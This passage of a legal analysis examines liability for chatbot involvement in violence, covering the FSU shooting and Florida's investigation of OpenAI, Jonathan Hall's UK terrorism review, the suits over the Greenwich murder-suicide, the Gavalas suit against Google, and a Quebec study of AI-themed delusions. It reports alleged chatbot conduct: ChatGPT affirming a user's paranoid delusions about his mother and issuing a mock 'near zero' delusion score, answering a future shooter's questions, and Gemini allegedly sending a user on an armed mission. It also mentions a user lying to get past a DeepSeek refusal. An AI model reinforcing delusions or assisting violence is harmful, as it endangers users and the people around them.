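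Dadig may have had good reasons not to rely on ChatGPT's replies. Chail told almost nobody except Sarai what he was planning, so other people had little chance to object. Dadig had heard objections from the women, the gyms, the police and the courts, and a prosecutor would say that he simply preferred the chatbot because it agreed with him. Relying on the replies would also have given the prosecution a reason to produce the rest of the log. If it showed that he had hidden the protection orders from ChatGPT, he would look manipulative, as Roberts did when he claimed to be writing a book. If he had disclosed them and ChatGPT had still told him to carry on, his case for mitigation would be stronger, but the log would also prove that he had the orders in mind when he decided to ignore them.

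## The Florida State University shooting: could a company be criminally responsible?

The indictment in Dadig's case quoted ChatGPT's encouragement but charged only Dadig. In Florida, the attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI itself. It concerns Phoenix Ikner, a student who allegedly shot two people dead at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025, after asking ChatGPT about guns, the campus and the likely public reaction to a shooting. Uthmeier says that a person who had given the same answers would face a murder charge.

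### Nine charges and a trial in 2027

The shooting killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, a 45-year-old father from South Carolina, and injured six others. Ikner, who was 20 at the time, has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, according to AP's *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (2025). Prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty.

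The trial date has moved from November 2025 to March 2026, then to October 2026, and now to June 2027, as Chaney reported in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026). One reason is that Ikner's public defender withdrew, citing a conflict of interest. His new lawyer, Blake Johnson, asked for more time at a hearing in May 2026, where the court also heard that some witnesses might have to give evidence in Norway. ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect appears in court for first time* (2026) describes an impatient judge, Lance Neff, who asked why the defence needed dozens of eyewitnesses to events caught on camera.

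Neff was referring to two of the alleged acts. If the video is clear, the defence may find it hard to dispute who fired, and Ikner's state of mind will matter more. No press report describes a psychiatric assessment or a notice of an insanity defence. Florida's insanity test resembles M'Naghten, but the defendant must prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the English balance of probabilities. A disorder that falls short of insanity could still help him avoid execution, because Florida law lists extreme mental or emotional disturbance as a mitigating factor in capital cases.

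### What Ikner asked

In a 31 July 2025 filing, the prosecution listed more than 270 OpenAI images and ChatGPT conversations as exhibits, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim*. Journalists later obtained the messages from the state attorney's office.

After a failed attempt to date a girl, Ikner asked ChatGPT what the point of life was "when everybody sees you as a bug". The chatbot offered consolation, ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports. He then asked, "If there was a shooting at FSU, how would the country react?" The New York Times' *Criminal inquiry into ChatGPT after claims chatbot advised university shooter suspect* reports that he asked this on the day of the shooting, and that he also asked that day when the student union was busiest.

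Uthmeier goes further, saying that ChatGPT told Ikner what type of gun to use and which ammunition went with it. FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that it had advised "the shooter on what time of day would be appropriate for the shooting". That wording implies that ChatGPT had been told of an attack and helped to schedule it, whereas a student who wanted to avoid a lunch queue might also ask the question in the Times report. Which description is fairer depends on the order of the messages and how much Ikner had already revealed, and the press extracts do not establish either.

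The state attorney, Jack Campbell, has declined to discuss the ChatGPT evidence before trial, so his plans for it are unknown. Most obviously, he could use it as Seoul prosecutors used Kim's questions. First-degree murder generally requires premeditation, and a person who asks about the public reaction and the busiest hour, then shoots people near the student union shortly before lunch, seems to have thought about the victims and the publicity. As in the Abugharbieh case, prosecutors could also use the messages to argue for a death sentence.

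No report describes the defence using the log. It is most likely to help Ikner in mitigation, because he wrote the messages about despair before he had any reason to impress a jury. But despair is not psychosis, and nothing in the published extracts looks like a delusion. On that evidence, his use of ChatGPT resembles Roberts's more than Chail's, although a psychiatrist who read the whole log might see something that reporters did not.

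### Florida investigates OpenAI

Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026 in a post that accused the company of having "facilitated" the shooting, according to *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Fabbro, 2026). On 21 April he said the Office of Statewide Prosecution had begun a criminal investigation after reviewing Ikner's chat logs.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* sets out the legal theory. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can count as a principal, as responsible as the person who carries it out. "If ChatGPT were a person," Uthmeier said, "it would be facing charges for murder." He accepted that ChatGPT is not a person, but argued that companies have long faced criminal charges, so his office had a duty to find out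 whether OpenAI was culpable. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that he also said investigating a language model would take his office into "uncharted territory".

His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten others, users who threaten themselves, and cooperation with the police, including the reporting of possible crimes. The office also asked for the dates of any changes to these materials, a list of the employees who work on ChatGPT, and charts of OpenAI's management on three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting.

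These records could show what OpenAI knew about dangerous users and which managers were responsible for dealing with them. The published list does not include safety test results or records of design decisions, which would matter more if prosecutors wanted to argue that OpenAI had built or released ChatGPT recklessly.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, called the shooting a tragedy. WYSU (2026) reports that she said ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The company told WPTV that it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, identified an account it believed was Ikner's, and passed the information to the police. If that is the full sequence of events, nobody at OpenAI knew about his messages before the shooting.

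On 1 June Uthmeier also brought a civil case against OpenAI, separate from the federal suit by Chabba's widow. In September he proposed a law that would create criminal penalties for companies when their chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Later that month, on 28 September, he asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction to halt the development of ChatGPT and restrict the company. He argues that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

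By early December, nobody had reported criminal charges against OpenAI. The proposed law suggests that Uthmeier himself may doubt that existing law is enough.

### Whose intention?

Uthmeier's summary of the law on principals leaves out the requirement of intent. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, a helper is guilty only if he consciously intended the crime to happen, and did or said something that was meant to help and did help.

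ChatGPT's answers could meet the requirement of helping. The information being public is no defence. Someone who wants a robbery to succeed and reads the robber the opening hours from the bank's door has helped him. But Ikner was a student at FSU and could probably have guessed that the union was busy around lunchtime, so it is uncertain how much ChatGPT's answer on that point added.

The intention is much harder to find. Even if ChatGPT's training gave it something like a purpose, that would not help a prosecutor, because the program cannot be an accomplice here, just as it could not be one in Dadig's case.

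Companies such as OpenAI are legal persons and can be guilty of causing deaths. In 2020 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started. Because a company has no mind of its own, American courts generally attribute to it the crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Under the murder theory, prosecutors would therefore have to show that an employee intended Ikner, or someone like him, to kill. No public evidence suggests that any employee did.

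OpenAI's staff must have known that a few of their hundreds of millions of users would ask for help with violence. The US Supreme Court found such general knowledge insufficient in a comparable civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul had sued social media companies for aiding the attack. The companies knew that the group used their platforms, but the court held that this knowledge, and their failure to keep the group off, did not amount to aiding the attack. Uthmeier could reply that Twitter carried messages other people had written, whereas ChatGPT composed its answers for Ikner. That difference connects OpenAI more closely to the crime but still does not establish intent.

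A charge based on recklessness would fit the facts better. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", a reckless disregard for human life. It does not require that the defendant wanted anyone to die. Such a charge is sometimes possible even when another person deliberately carried out the shooting. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley, the parents of a teenage school shooter, of involuntary manslaughter. They had bought him a gun and, prosecutors argued, ignored clear signs of his distress.

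Unlike the Crumbleys, who knew their son, OpenAI's engineers did not know Ikner. Prosecutors would have to show that particular people at the company knew of a specific danger and disregarded it. The best evidence might be that a manager decided to release ChatGPT despite an internal test in which it answered a despairing user's questions about a mass shooting. Prosecutors would then have to prove that ChatGPT's answers to Ikner contributed to the deaths, even though he could have found much of the same information elsewhere.

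### Would a human have faced charges?

Uthmeier said his prosecutors had told him that if a person had been on the other end of the screen, they would charge that person with murder. Whether they are right depends on what the person would have been thinking, which cannot be determined from the answers alone.

If Ikner had put his questions to three strangers, they could have answered factually without committing a crime. A gun-shop assistant could have explained which ammunition fits which gun, a barista in the student union could have said when the queue is longest, and a politics lecturer could have described how Americans respond to campus shootings.

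If one friend gets all the questions by text message, some of them on the day of the attack, and already knows that Ikner feels worthless, that friend ought to be alarmed. As with a friend advising Dadig, his guilt depends on whether he intends the crime to succeed. He is innocent if he thinks the questions are morbid curiosity or research for an essay. The case is harder if he suspects the truth and answers anyway. Suspicion is not the intent that Florida requires, but jurors might infer intent from a precise and well-timed answer.

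Police would probably question such a friend, and prosecutors might well charge him, since a charge requires only probable cause. A conviction would require proof of his mental state. Uthmeier's comparison imagines ChatGPT as a person and so assumes a mental state, which his case against OpenAI lacks. His prosecutors may have read more incriminating replies than the press has quoted. If Ikner's messages had revealed his plan and ChatGPT's replies had encouraged it, the comparison with a guilty friend would be much closer.

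The comparison exposes a weakness in OpenAI's answer. Waters defended the replies as facts from public sources. That would be a good defence for each of the three strangers, but ChatGPT was more like the friend, because one user had told it about his despair and then asked about a shooting and about crowds. A careful listener would have connected these messages. ChatGPT's failure to do so counts against its design, which supports an argument about recklessness rather than a charge of murder.

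### Jonathan Hall and the "wicked child"

The fullest official analysis of this problem comes from Britain. Jonathan Hall KC was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026. In January 2024 he called for new laws on chatbots that could radicalise their users and argued that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences", according to the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. He examined the question at length in a report to Parliament eighteen months later.

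In that report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), he compared generative AI to a "wicked child", capable of harm but too young for criminal responsibility. A court looking for a culpable adult would have to examine the child's whole upbringing. Many people contribute to a model, from those who supply its data to those who host it, and none of them can predict exactly what it will write. Hall considered which of them terrorism law could reasonably punish:

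| Conduct | Hall's view |
| --- | --- |
| Making a general-purpose model with too little attention to safeguards | Too remote from the harm, as with a manufacturer of knives |
| Offering a general-purpose model for download | Too remote for terrorism offences, though online safety duties might apply |
| Removing a model's safeguards | Too remote, unless the aim is to generate terrorist content |
| Supplying data chosen to make a model produce terrorist content | Possible candidate for prosecution |
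| Building a chatbot designed to produce terrorist content | Possible candidate for prosecution |

Hall cited Chail's conversations with Sarai as an example of what he called a closed loop, in which a lonely person and a chatbot talk with nobody else present to disagree. He knew of no other case in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack. His statement was out of date 16 days after the report came out, when Florida prosecutors listed Ikner's conversations as exhibits.

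British terrorism law hardly applies to a private conversation between a user and a chatbot. Encouraging a chatbot to support terrorism is not an offence, because the chatbot is not a person. Its replies are not publications, because they reach only the user. If the conversation is lawful, someone who built the chatbot to hold such conversations is not assisting an offence when a user has one. The law does apply once the user starts preparing an attack, and to anyone who builds or distributes a model intending to help attackers.

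Hall then turned to the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offence to encourage or assist a crime even if nobody goes on to commit it. The Act covers crimes other than terrorism, so it could in principle apply to a shooting like the one at FSU. The prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to help, or believed both that a crime would be committed and that his act would help. Doing nothing can be enough if the defendant had a duty to act. People have a duty in English law to deal with dangers they have created, a rule the courts developed in the case of a man who started a fire with a cigarette. Hall thought it "highly doubtful" that the creator of a model has a similar duty to prevent its misuse, because no court has applied the rule to a tool for producing words.

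He also gave an example of why courts should hesitate. Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper near a London mosque in 2017, was obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs. The BBC was not liable and had no duty to consider that a viewer might react that way. A chatbot's reply differs from a broadcast because it answers one person, who may have just described his plans. The example is therefore a weaker defence for OpenAI than for the BBC, but it shows how reluctant courts are to blame speakers for what their audience does.

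### An offence aimed at purpose-built chatbots

Hall suggests a remedy modelled on the law on hacking tools. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make or supply a program intending someone to use it for hacking, and prosecutors need not link the maker to any particular hacker. A similar offence could cover chatbots designed to produce terrorist material.

Hall saw problems with drafting such an offence. A broad version would catch satirists, and Hall had experimented with a chatbot that posed as Osama bin Laden. It could also catch the makers of every general assistant. A developer with millions of users may be virtually certain that someone will get terrorist content from the model, and English law can treat a virtually certain result as intended. A narrow version would be hard to prove, because only some extreme material breaks terrorism law. Hall preferred an offence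 of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred based on race, religion or sexuality. But he found little evidence that chatbot radicalisation was a large enough problem to need a new law.

His proposal would not have helped in any of the cases so far, because none of the chatbots was designed to promote hatred or killing. Replika's maker had offered Sarai as a virtual girlfriend, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek are general assistants. The danger came from ordinary products that agreed too readily or failed to detect what a user was planning, which Hall considered too remote to punish.

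The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, replied in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (2025) that existing law generally covers AI intended for terrorism, but acknowledged "practical challenges" in applying it to developers and data engineers. She agreed to include Hall's recommendation in the government's wider plans for AI legislation, but did not commit to a particular offence. Hall later warned in *Online Safety Act 2.0* (2026) that new online safety rules depend on a regulator that notices breaches and is willing to act, and that even then enforcement takes time.

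Uthmeier's proposed law appears to base liability on what a chatbot did rather than what its makers designed it for. That would cover general assistants, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much fault to require. If a harmful answer alone were enough, a company could be guilty whenever a user lied to get past a refusal, as Roberts did with DeepSeek. If prosecutors had to prove that managers knew of a specific weakness and left it in place, they would need internal tests and design records that the published subpoena does not list.

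## The Greenwich killing: detailed chat evidence and no defendant to try

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, beat and strangled his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the house they shared in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, and then stabbed himself to death. He had posted hours of video of his conversations with ChatGPT, so the chat evidence is much fuller than in Whittemore's case. His death ruled out a criminal trial, and the argument over ChatGPT's influence moved to the civil courts, where his mother's estate and his own have each sued OpenAI.

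If Soelberg had survived, he might well have had an insanity defence. Connecticut excuses a defendant who, because of mental disease or defect, lacked substantial capacity either to appreciate that his conduct was wrongful or to control it. The part about control goes further than the tests in England and Maine. Because he died, no forensic psychiatrist could ask him what he believed when he attacked his mother.

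### What he filmed and what the estates allege

Soelberg's mental health began to decline in 2018, four years before ChatGPT existed. He divorced, moved in with his mother and showed signs of unsafe drinking and suicidal behaviour. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate, says in *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* that from early 2025 he spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

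His YouTube videos are the strongest evidence of what ChatGPT told him. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, describe several hours of them. In the chats he scrolls through, ChatGPT tells him that he is not mentally ill, agrees that people are conspiring against him and says he has a divine purpose. Press reports soon after the deaths gave more examples, apparently from the same posts. When he asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages, it praised his "great eye" and linked symbols on the receipt to his mother and a demon.

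He also thought a printer was spying on him, because it blinked when he walked past. Collins and colleagues report that ChatGPT affirmed this belief. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* quotes the complaint by his mother's estate, which alleges that ChatGPT called the device "not just a printer" and told him that his mother knew it was being used against him.

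At one point Soelberg asked for a clinical evaluation, which suggests he still had some doubt. According to his estate's lawyers, ChatGPT produced a mock medical report that put his "Delusion Risk Score" at "Near zero". This reply looked like a professional opinion, whereas Sarai had dismissed Chail's similar question in a sentence. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata said the chats showed common psychotic themes of paranoia and persecution, though his comment on the messages was not a diagnosis.

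Some of the allegations go beyond anything published. The estate of Soelberg's mother says that ChatGPT never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. Outsiders cannot check this without the full chat log, which the estate says OpenAI has refused to provide. Collins and colleagues report that the public chats contain no specific conversation about killing his mother or himself, yet Hagens Berman says on its case page that ChatGPT "convinced and encouraged" him to do both. Soelberg chose what to film and may have left out replies that disagreed with him.

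### Two estates, two suits

| | Suit over Adams's death | Suit over Soelberg's death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plaintiff | First County Bank, executor of her estate | Emily Lyons, administrator of his estate |
| Filed | 11 December 2025, California state court in San Francisco | 29 December 2025, federal court in San Francisco |
| Defendants | OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, 20 unnamed employees and investors | OpenAI companies, Altman, 20 unnamed employees and investors |
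| Central claim | ChatGPT contributed to the killing | ChatGPT contributed to the suicide |
| Remedies sought | Damages, including punitive damages, and an order requiring safeguards | Damages, including punitive damages, and further safety measures |

According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, both estates accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, under both negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. They also bring claims for wrongful death and under California's unfair competition law.

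The bank also alleges that before GPT-4o launched in May 2024, Altman overrode objections from the safety team and OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week. SpaceDaily's *ChatGPT blamed for US murder-suicide in lawsuit* (2025) reports the allegation that Microsoft approved the release despite knowing about the shortened testing.

### Is ChatGPT a defective product?

Strict liability traditionally covers tangible products rather than services, as SCOCAblog's *The Platform Is the Product* explains, and ChatGPT could count as either. Californian courts have already faced this problem with social media. In October 2023 a judge rejected users' product liability claims but let a negligence claim continue, according to *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third-Party Misconduct* (2024). In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. The Greenwich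 estates could therefore win on negligence even if a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

If ChatGPT is a product, California law offers two ways to prove that its design was defective. The first is to show that it was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect. Lyons relies on this test when she argues that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions and so endanger the user's family. The second is to show that the design caused the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

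The second test could give different results for the different features that the estates criticise. ChatGPT's memory allegedly let it build on Soelberg's delusions from one conversation to the next, but memory is useful to most people and OpenAI could readily defend it. OpenAI would find it harder to defend the bank's allegation that it stopped requiring ChatGPT to reject users' false premises. Lyons also alleges that ChatGPT did not recognise signs of paranoid psychosis or end conversations that put an identifiable person at risk.

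The failure-to-warn claims look weaker. A notice that ChatGPT sometimes confirms false beliefs would probably have had little effect on a man who thought he had made it conscious. Adams never used ChatGPT, so she would not have seen an on-screen notice.

### Could OpenAI have foreseen a killing?

Negligence generally requires that a reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm. Failure to warn depends on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, about the risk. Neither claim requires the estates to show that OpenAI could have predicted what Soelberg in particular would do.

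Suicide was probably easier to foresee than homicide, because some of the unhappy people who turn to a chatbot for comfort will obviously want to die. Collins and colleagues describe the bank's suit as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. But Hilliard's remarks on Chail had been public for seven months when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and they described a psychotic man confiding an assassination plan to a companion chatbot. The bank could cite them as a warning to the whole industry, although they concerned another company's product and an intention Chail had formed before he used the chatbot.

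OpenAI's position in the federal suit by Chabba's widow suggests how it might reply to the Greenwich estates. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped him. The published Greenwich chats also reveal no plan to kill, but the estates' theory does not depend on one. They argue that agreeing with a paranoid man that his mother is an enemy is dangerous whether or not he mentions violence.

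A company is in a much worse legal position once someone has warned it about a particular user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that she was in immediate danger from him. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). There are no reports that anyone warned OpenAI about Soelberg.

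### What ChatGPT added to the illness

The estates must also prove that ChatGPT's defects were a substantial factor in the deaths. Lyons alleges that the deaths would not have happened "but for Mr. Soelberg's 'relationship' with ChatGPT", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

Soelberg's earlier illness does not defeat that claim by itself. A defendant who injures an unusually fragile person is liable even if a healthier person would have been unharmed. But a jury would have to decide what the illness would have led to without ChatGPT. Lyons concedes that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world. The bank says that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusional thinking, which implies that the delusions began with him, but Lyons alleges that ChatGPT later began "independently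 suggesting delusions".

The most important fact may be whether Soelberg or ChatGPT first described Adams as an enemy. In two of the best-known examples, Soelberg seems to have raised the initial suspicion. He noticed the blinking printer, and he told ChatGPT that his mother and a friend had tried to drug him through his car's air vents. ChatGPT then allegedly described her as a knowing participant in the surveillance and the drugging as part of a coordinated assassination attempt. That would be delusion reinforcement, and it could be a cause of her death. However, people with persecutory delusions often come to suspect those they live with, so he might have turned on her anyway. It might be possible to tell from the full log whether his fear of her grew after ChatGPT's replies or was already fixed.

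The killing was also Soelberg's own act. Someone else's deliberate crime can break the legal chain between a company's carelessness and the harm, but usually not when the company's conduct was careless because it risked that kind of crime. A landlord who ignores a broken lock, for instance, doesn't escape liability just because a burglar chose to come in. The bank can similarly argue that telling Soelberg his mother was plotting against him was careless because it might lead him to attack her.

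Lyons has a harder task than the bank. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own choice, unless the defendant's wrongdoing caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. Lyons therefore needs, more than the bank does, to show that Soelberg had lost control of himself. His estate must also ask a jury to compensate it for his death even though he had just killed his mother.

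### OpenAI's defences and the rulings so far

OpenAI called the deaths "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. Its reported arguments in court have concerned where and when the cases should be heard rather than what ChatGPT did.

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the bank's suit with 11 others, a step that OpenAI supported and the bank opposed (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). He paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. During the pause, OpenAI could not pursue a challenge to the bank's complaint, and the bank could not file a motion to force OpenAI to hand over evidence such as the chat log.

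OpenAI then asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's suit or pause it during the state case, arguing that the two largely duplicated each other. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he wrote that the company's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that he had to defer to the state court. He also reasoned that ChatGPT might have encouraged delusions in a way that caused one death but not the other, and that OpenAI might have known of a risk of suicide but not of a risk to other people.

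Hagens Berman's case page correctly lists this ruling as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but that could mislead because Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused anything. In late November the page showed no later ruling, although the case had passed to Judge William Orrick. By early December nobody had reported a decision on the merits of either suit.

OpenAI may still invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for publishing what other people have written. No report describes OpenAI using that defence in the Greenwich suits, and it would be a poor fit because ChatGPT itself composed the answers to Soelberg's questions. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports two March 2026 decisions involving Facebook that illustrate the difference. The same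 judge held that Section 230 covered a claim that Facebook's algorithms had spread fraudulent advertisements, but not a claim that its generative AI had helped to write them.

Free speech is another possible defence. OpenAI has raised it in the Florida litigation, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The companion chatbot company Character Technologies made the same argument when it was sued over a teenage user's suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, and Futurism quotes her as writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The question remains unsettled because her ruling came early in the case and Character Technologies later settled with the family.

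### Why a guilty killer does not clear the company

In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Soelberg killed his mother and intended to, and the court would have considered whether illness excused him. In the civil suits, the estates have to show only that OpenAI's fault, or a defect in ChatGPT, more likely than not contributed to the deaths. Punitive damages are harder to win because California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The allegation that Altman overrode his safety team matters most to the claim for punitive damages.

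Someone else's carelessness does not reduce a defendant's criminal guilt, but a civil jury can divide the blame. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter*, a 1991 California case, a man was assaulted in a bar's car park. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar for poor security and 5% to the victim, so the bar was still partly at fault despite the attacker's guilt.

In an invented example, a jury might value the loss of Adams's companionship at $10 million and assign 80% of the blame to her son and 20% to OpenAI. Under California's rules, OpenAI would then owe $2 million for that loss, though it could have to pay all of any purely financial losses. A civil jury could therefore assign a percentage to a chatbot's share of the blame, which the judge in Chail's case did not do. An insanity verdict for Soelberg would not have cleared OpenAI, and it would have made it harder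 to describe the killing as his free choice.

### The Gavalas suit against Google

In another suit, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot directly proposed an attack. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself on 2 October. His father sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in California on 4 March 2026. According to the complaint, as quoted in the Miami Herald, Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was conscious and in love with him, and that he had to free it from "digital captivity". On 29 and 30 September it allegedly sent him, armed with knives, to intercept a humanoid robot arriving at Miami International Airport (Proto Thema, *Gemini AI wife allegedly pushed man to plan bombing in Miami*, 2026). *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) adds that he was supposed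 to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses. The Miami Herald refers to a failed act of violence, but *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) says only that he scouted a possible mission. If the chat log contains these instructions, his father will find it easier than the Greenwich estates to connect the chatbot with the planned violence. He may also have better evidence that the company could have foreseen harm. *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot* (BroBible) reports the father's claim that Google's system flagged the account 38 times for sensitive queries and that no person ever reviewed the conversations.

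## Twenty-nine Quebec judgments: does a delusion about AI change the finding of danger?

The cases that make the news, such as Soelberg's and Whittemore's, tend to be the most shocking, so they cannot show whether people with delusions about AI are more dangerous than people with other delusions. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* (Hudon and Pagé, 2026) draws instead on Quebec's published court and tribunal decisions, including 29 judgments about people with psychosis whose delusions involved AI. Violence was more common where AI was at the centre of the delusion, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Hudon and Pagé did not record whether anyone in the sample had ever talked to a chatbot.

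### How a review board judges danger

In Canada, a person found not criminally responsible comes under a provincial review board. Quebec's board is part of the province's administrative tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du Québec (TAQ). According to a TAQ leaflet, the board hears from the person, the treating team and sometimes other witnesses, and later sends written reasons for its decision.

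The board decides, usually once a year, whether the person's mental state makes him a significant threat to public safety. It does not reconsider guilt. It can detain him, discharge him with conditions or discharge him unconditionally, and it must choose the least restrictive option that still protects the public.

Quebec's review board relies heavily on the treating psychiatrist's report. *Retrospective Review of the Criminal Code Review Board in Quebec* (Myszak, Leclair and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,721 of the board's judgments from 2023 and found that the board followed the treating team's recommendation in 84% of them. It was stricter than the team in 148 cases and more lenient in 79. Haddou, Sergerie-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to study when the board and psychiatrists agree. One of the best predictors of agreement was whether the psychiatrist's recommendation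 matched the board's previous decision. They concluded that the board tends to avoid risk and keep to its earlier decisions.

### Which judgments counted

Hudon and Pagé searched SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal database, in French and English for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "delusions" and "Review Board". They set no start date and stopped at the end of 2025, so some of the judgments may be older than ChatGPT. They included judgments that concerned someone with a diagnosed or alleged psychotic disorder, described a delusion involving AI, algorithms or technological surveillance, and discussed danger, detention, discharge or compulsory treatment. They left out judgments that mentioned AI only in passing or gave too little detail.

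They then coded AI as central or not central to each delusion. It was central if it organised the delusion, for instance by controlling the person's thoughts, explaining events or justifying his behaviour. "The AI is directing my actions" would count as central. AI was not central for someone who believed in a wide conspiracy and mentioned AI monitoring as one part of it. AI was central in 15 cases and not central in the other 14.

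| Finding in the judgment | AI central (15) | AI not central (14) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence towards others | 12 (80%) | 8 (57%) | 2.91 (0.63 to 13.45) |
| Violence attributed to AI | 9 (60%) | 2 (14%) | 9.00 (1.48 to 54.6) |
| Significant risk to the public | 13 (87%) | 9 (64%) | 3.60 (0.63 to 20.5) |
| Lack of insight into the illness | 13 (87%) | 8 (57%) | 4.89 (0.79 to 30.1) |
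| Refusing or not keeping to treatment | 9 (60%) | 4 (29%) | 3.75 (0.74 to 18.9) |

An odds ratio above 1 means the finding was more common when AI was central. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. Every finding in the table was more common in the AI-central group, but only the interval for violence attributed to AI excludes 1.

### Where the nine comes from

The odds of something are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. In the AI-central group, nine judgments attributed the behaviour to AI and six did not, so the odds were 9/6, or 1.5. In the other group they were 2/12, or about 0.17. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 9. The attribution was only about four times as likely in the AI-central group, not nine times, because the percentages were 60% and 14%.

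The interval is wide because the counts are small. The usual method uses the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is 2.20 here. Its standard error is the square root of 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/2 + 1/12, or about 0.93. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a range of about 1.5 to 55, very close to the published interval.

More than half of the sum under the square root comes from the 1/2, which represents the two judgments in the second group that blamed AI. The odds ratio would have been 5.5 with three such judgments instead of two, and 19.5 with only one.

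### Does the theme add risk?

Hudon and Pagé conclude that AI themes are "structural organizers of meaning and agency" and not a new cause of crime. In other words, a delusion centered on AI shapes how a person explains what he did but does not make him more likely to commit a crime.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is partly circular. AI could count as central if it justified the person's behaviour. The outcome, violence attributed to AI, required an explicit causal link between the AI belief and the behaviour that led to the proceedings. A man who said an AI had ordered him to hit his brother would probably meet both definitions with that one statement. The overlap is only partial, since six of the 15 central cases had no such link, but it must account for some of the ninefold difference.

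The second half has weak support. The interval for violence runs from 0.63 to 13.45, so a central AI delusion might reduce the odds of violence by about a third or multiply them by 13. If the true rates were 80% and 57%, a study would need roughly 130 judgments for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

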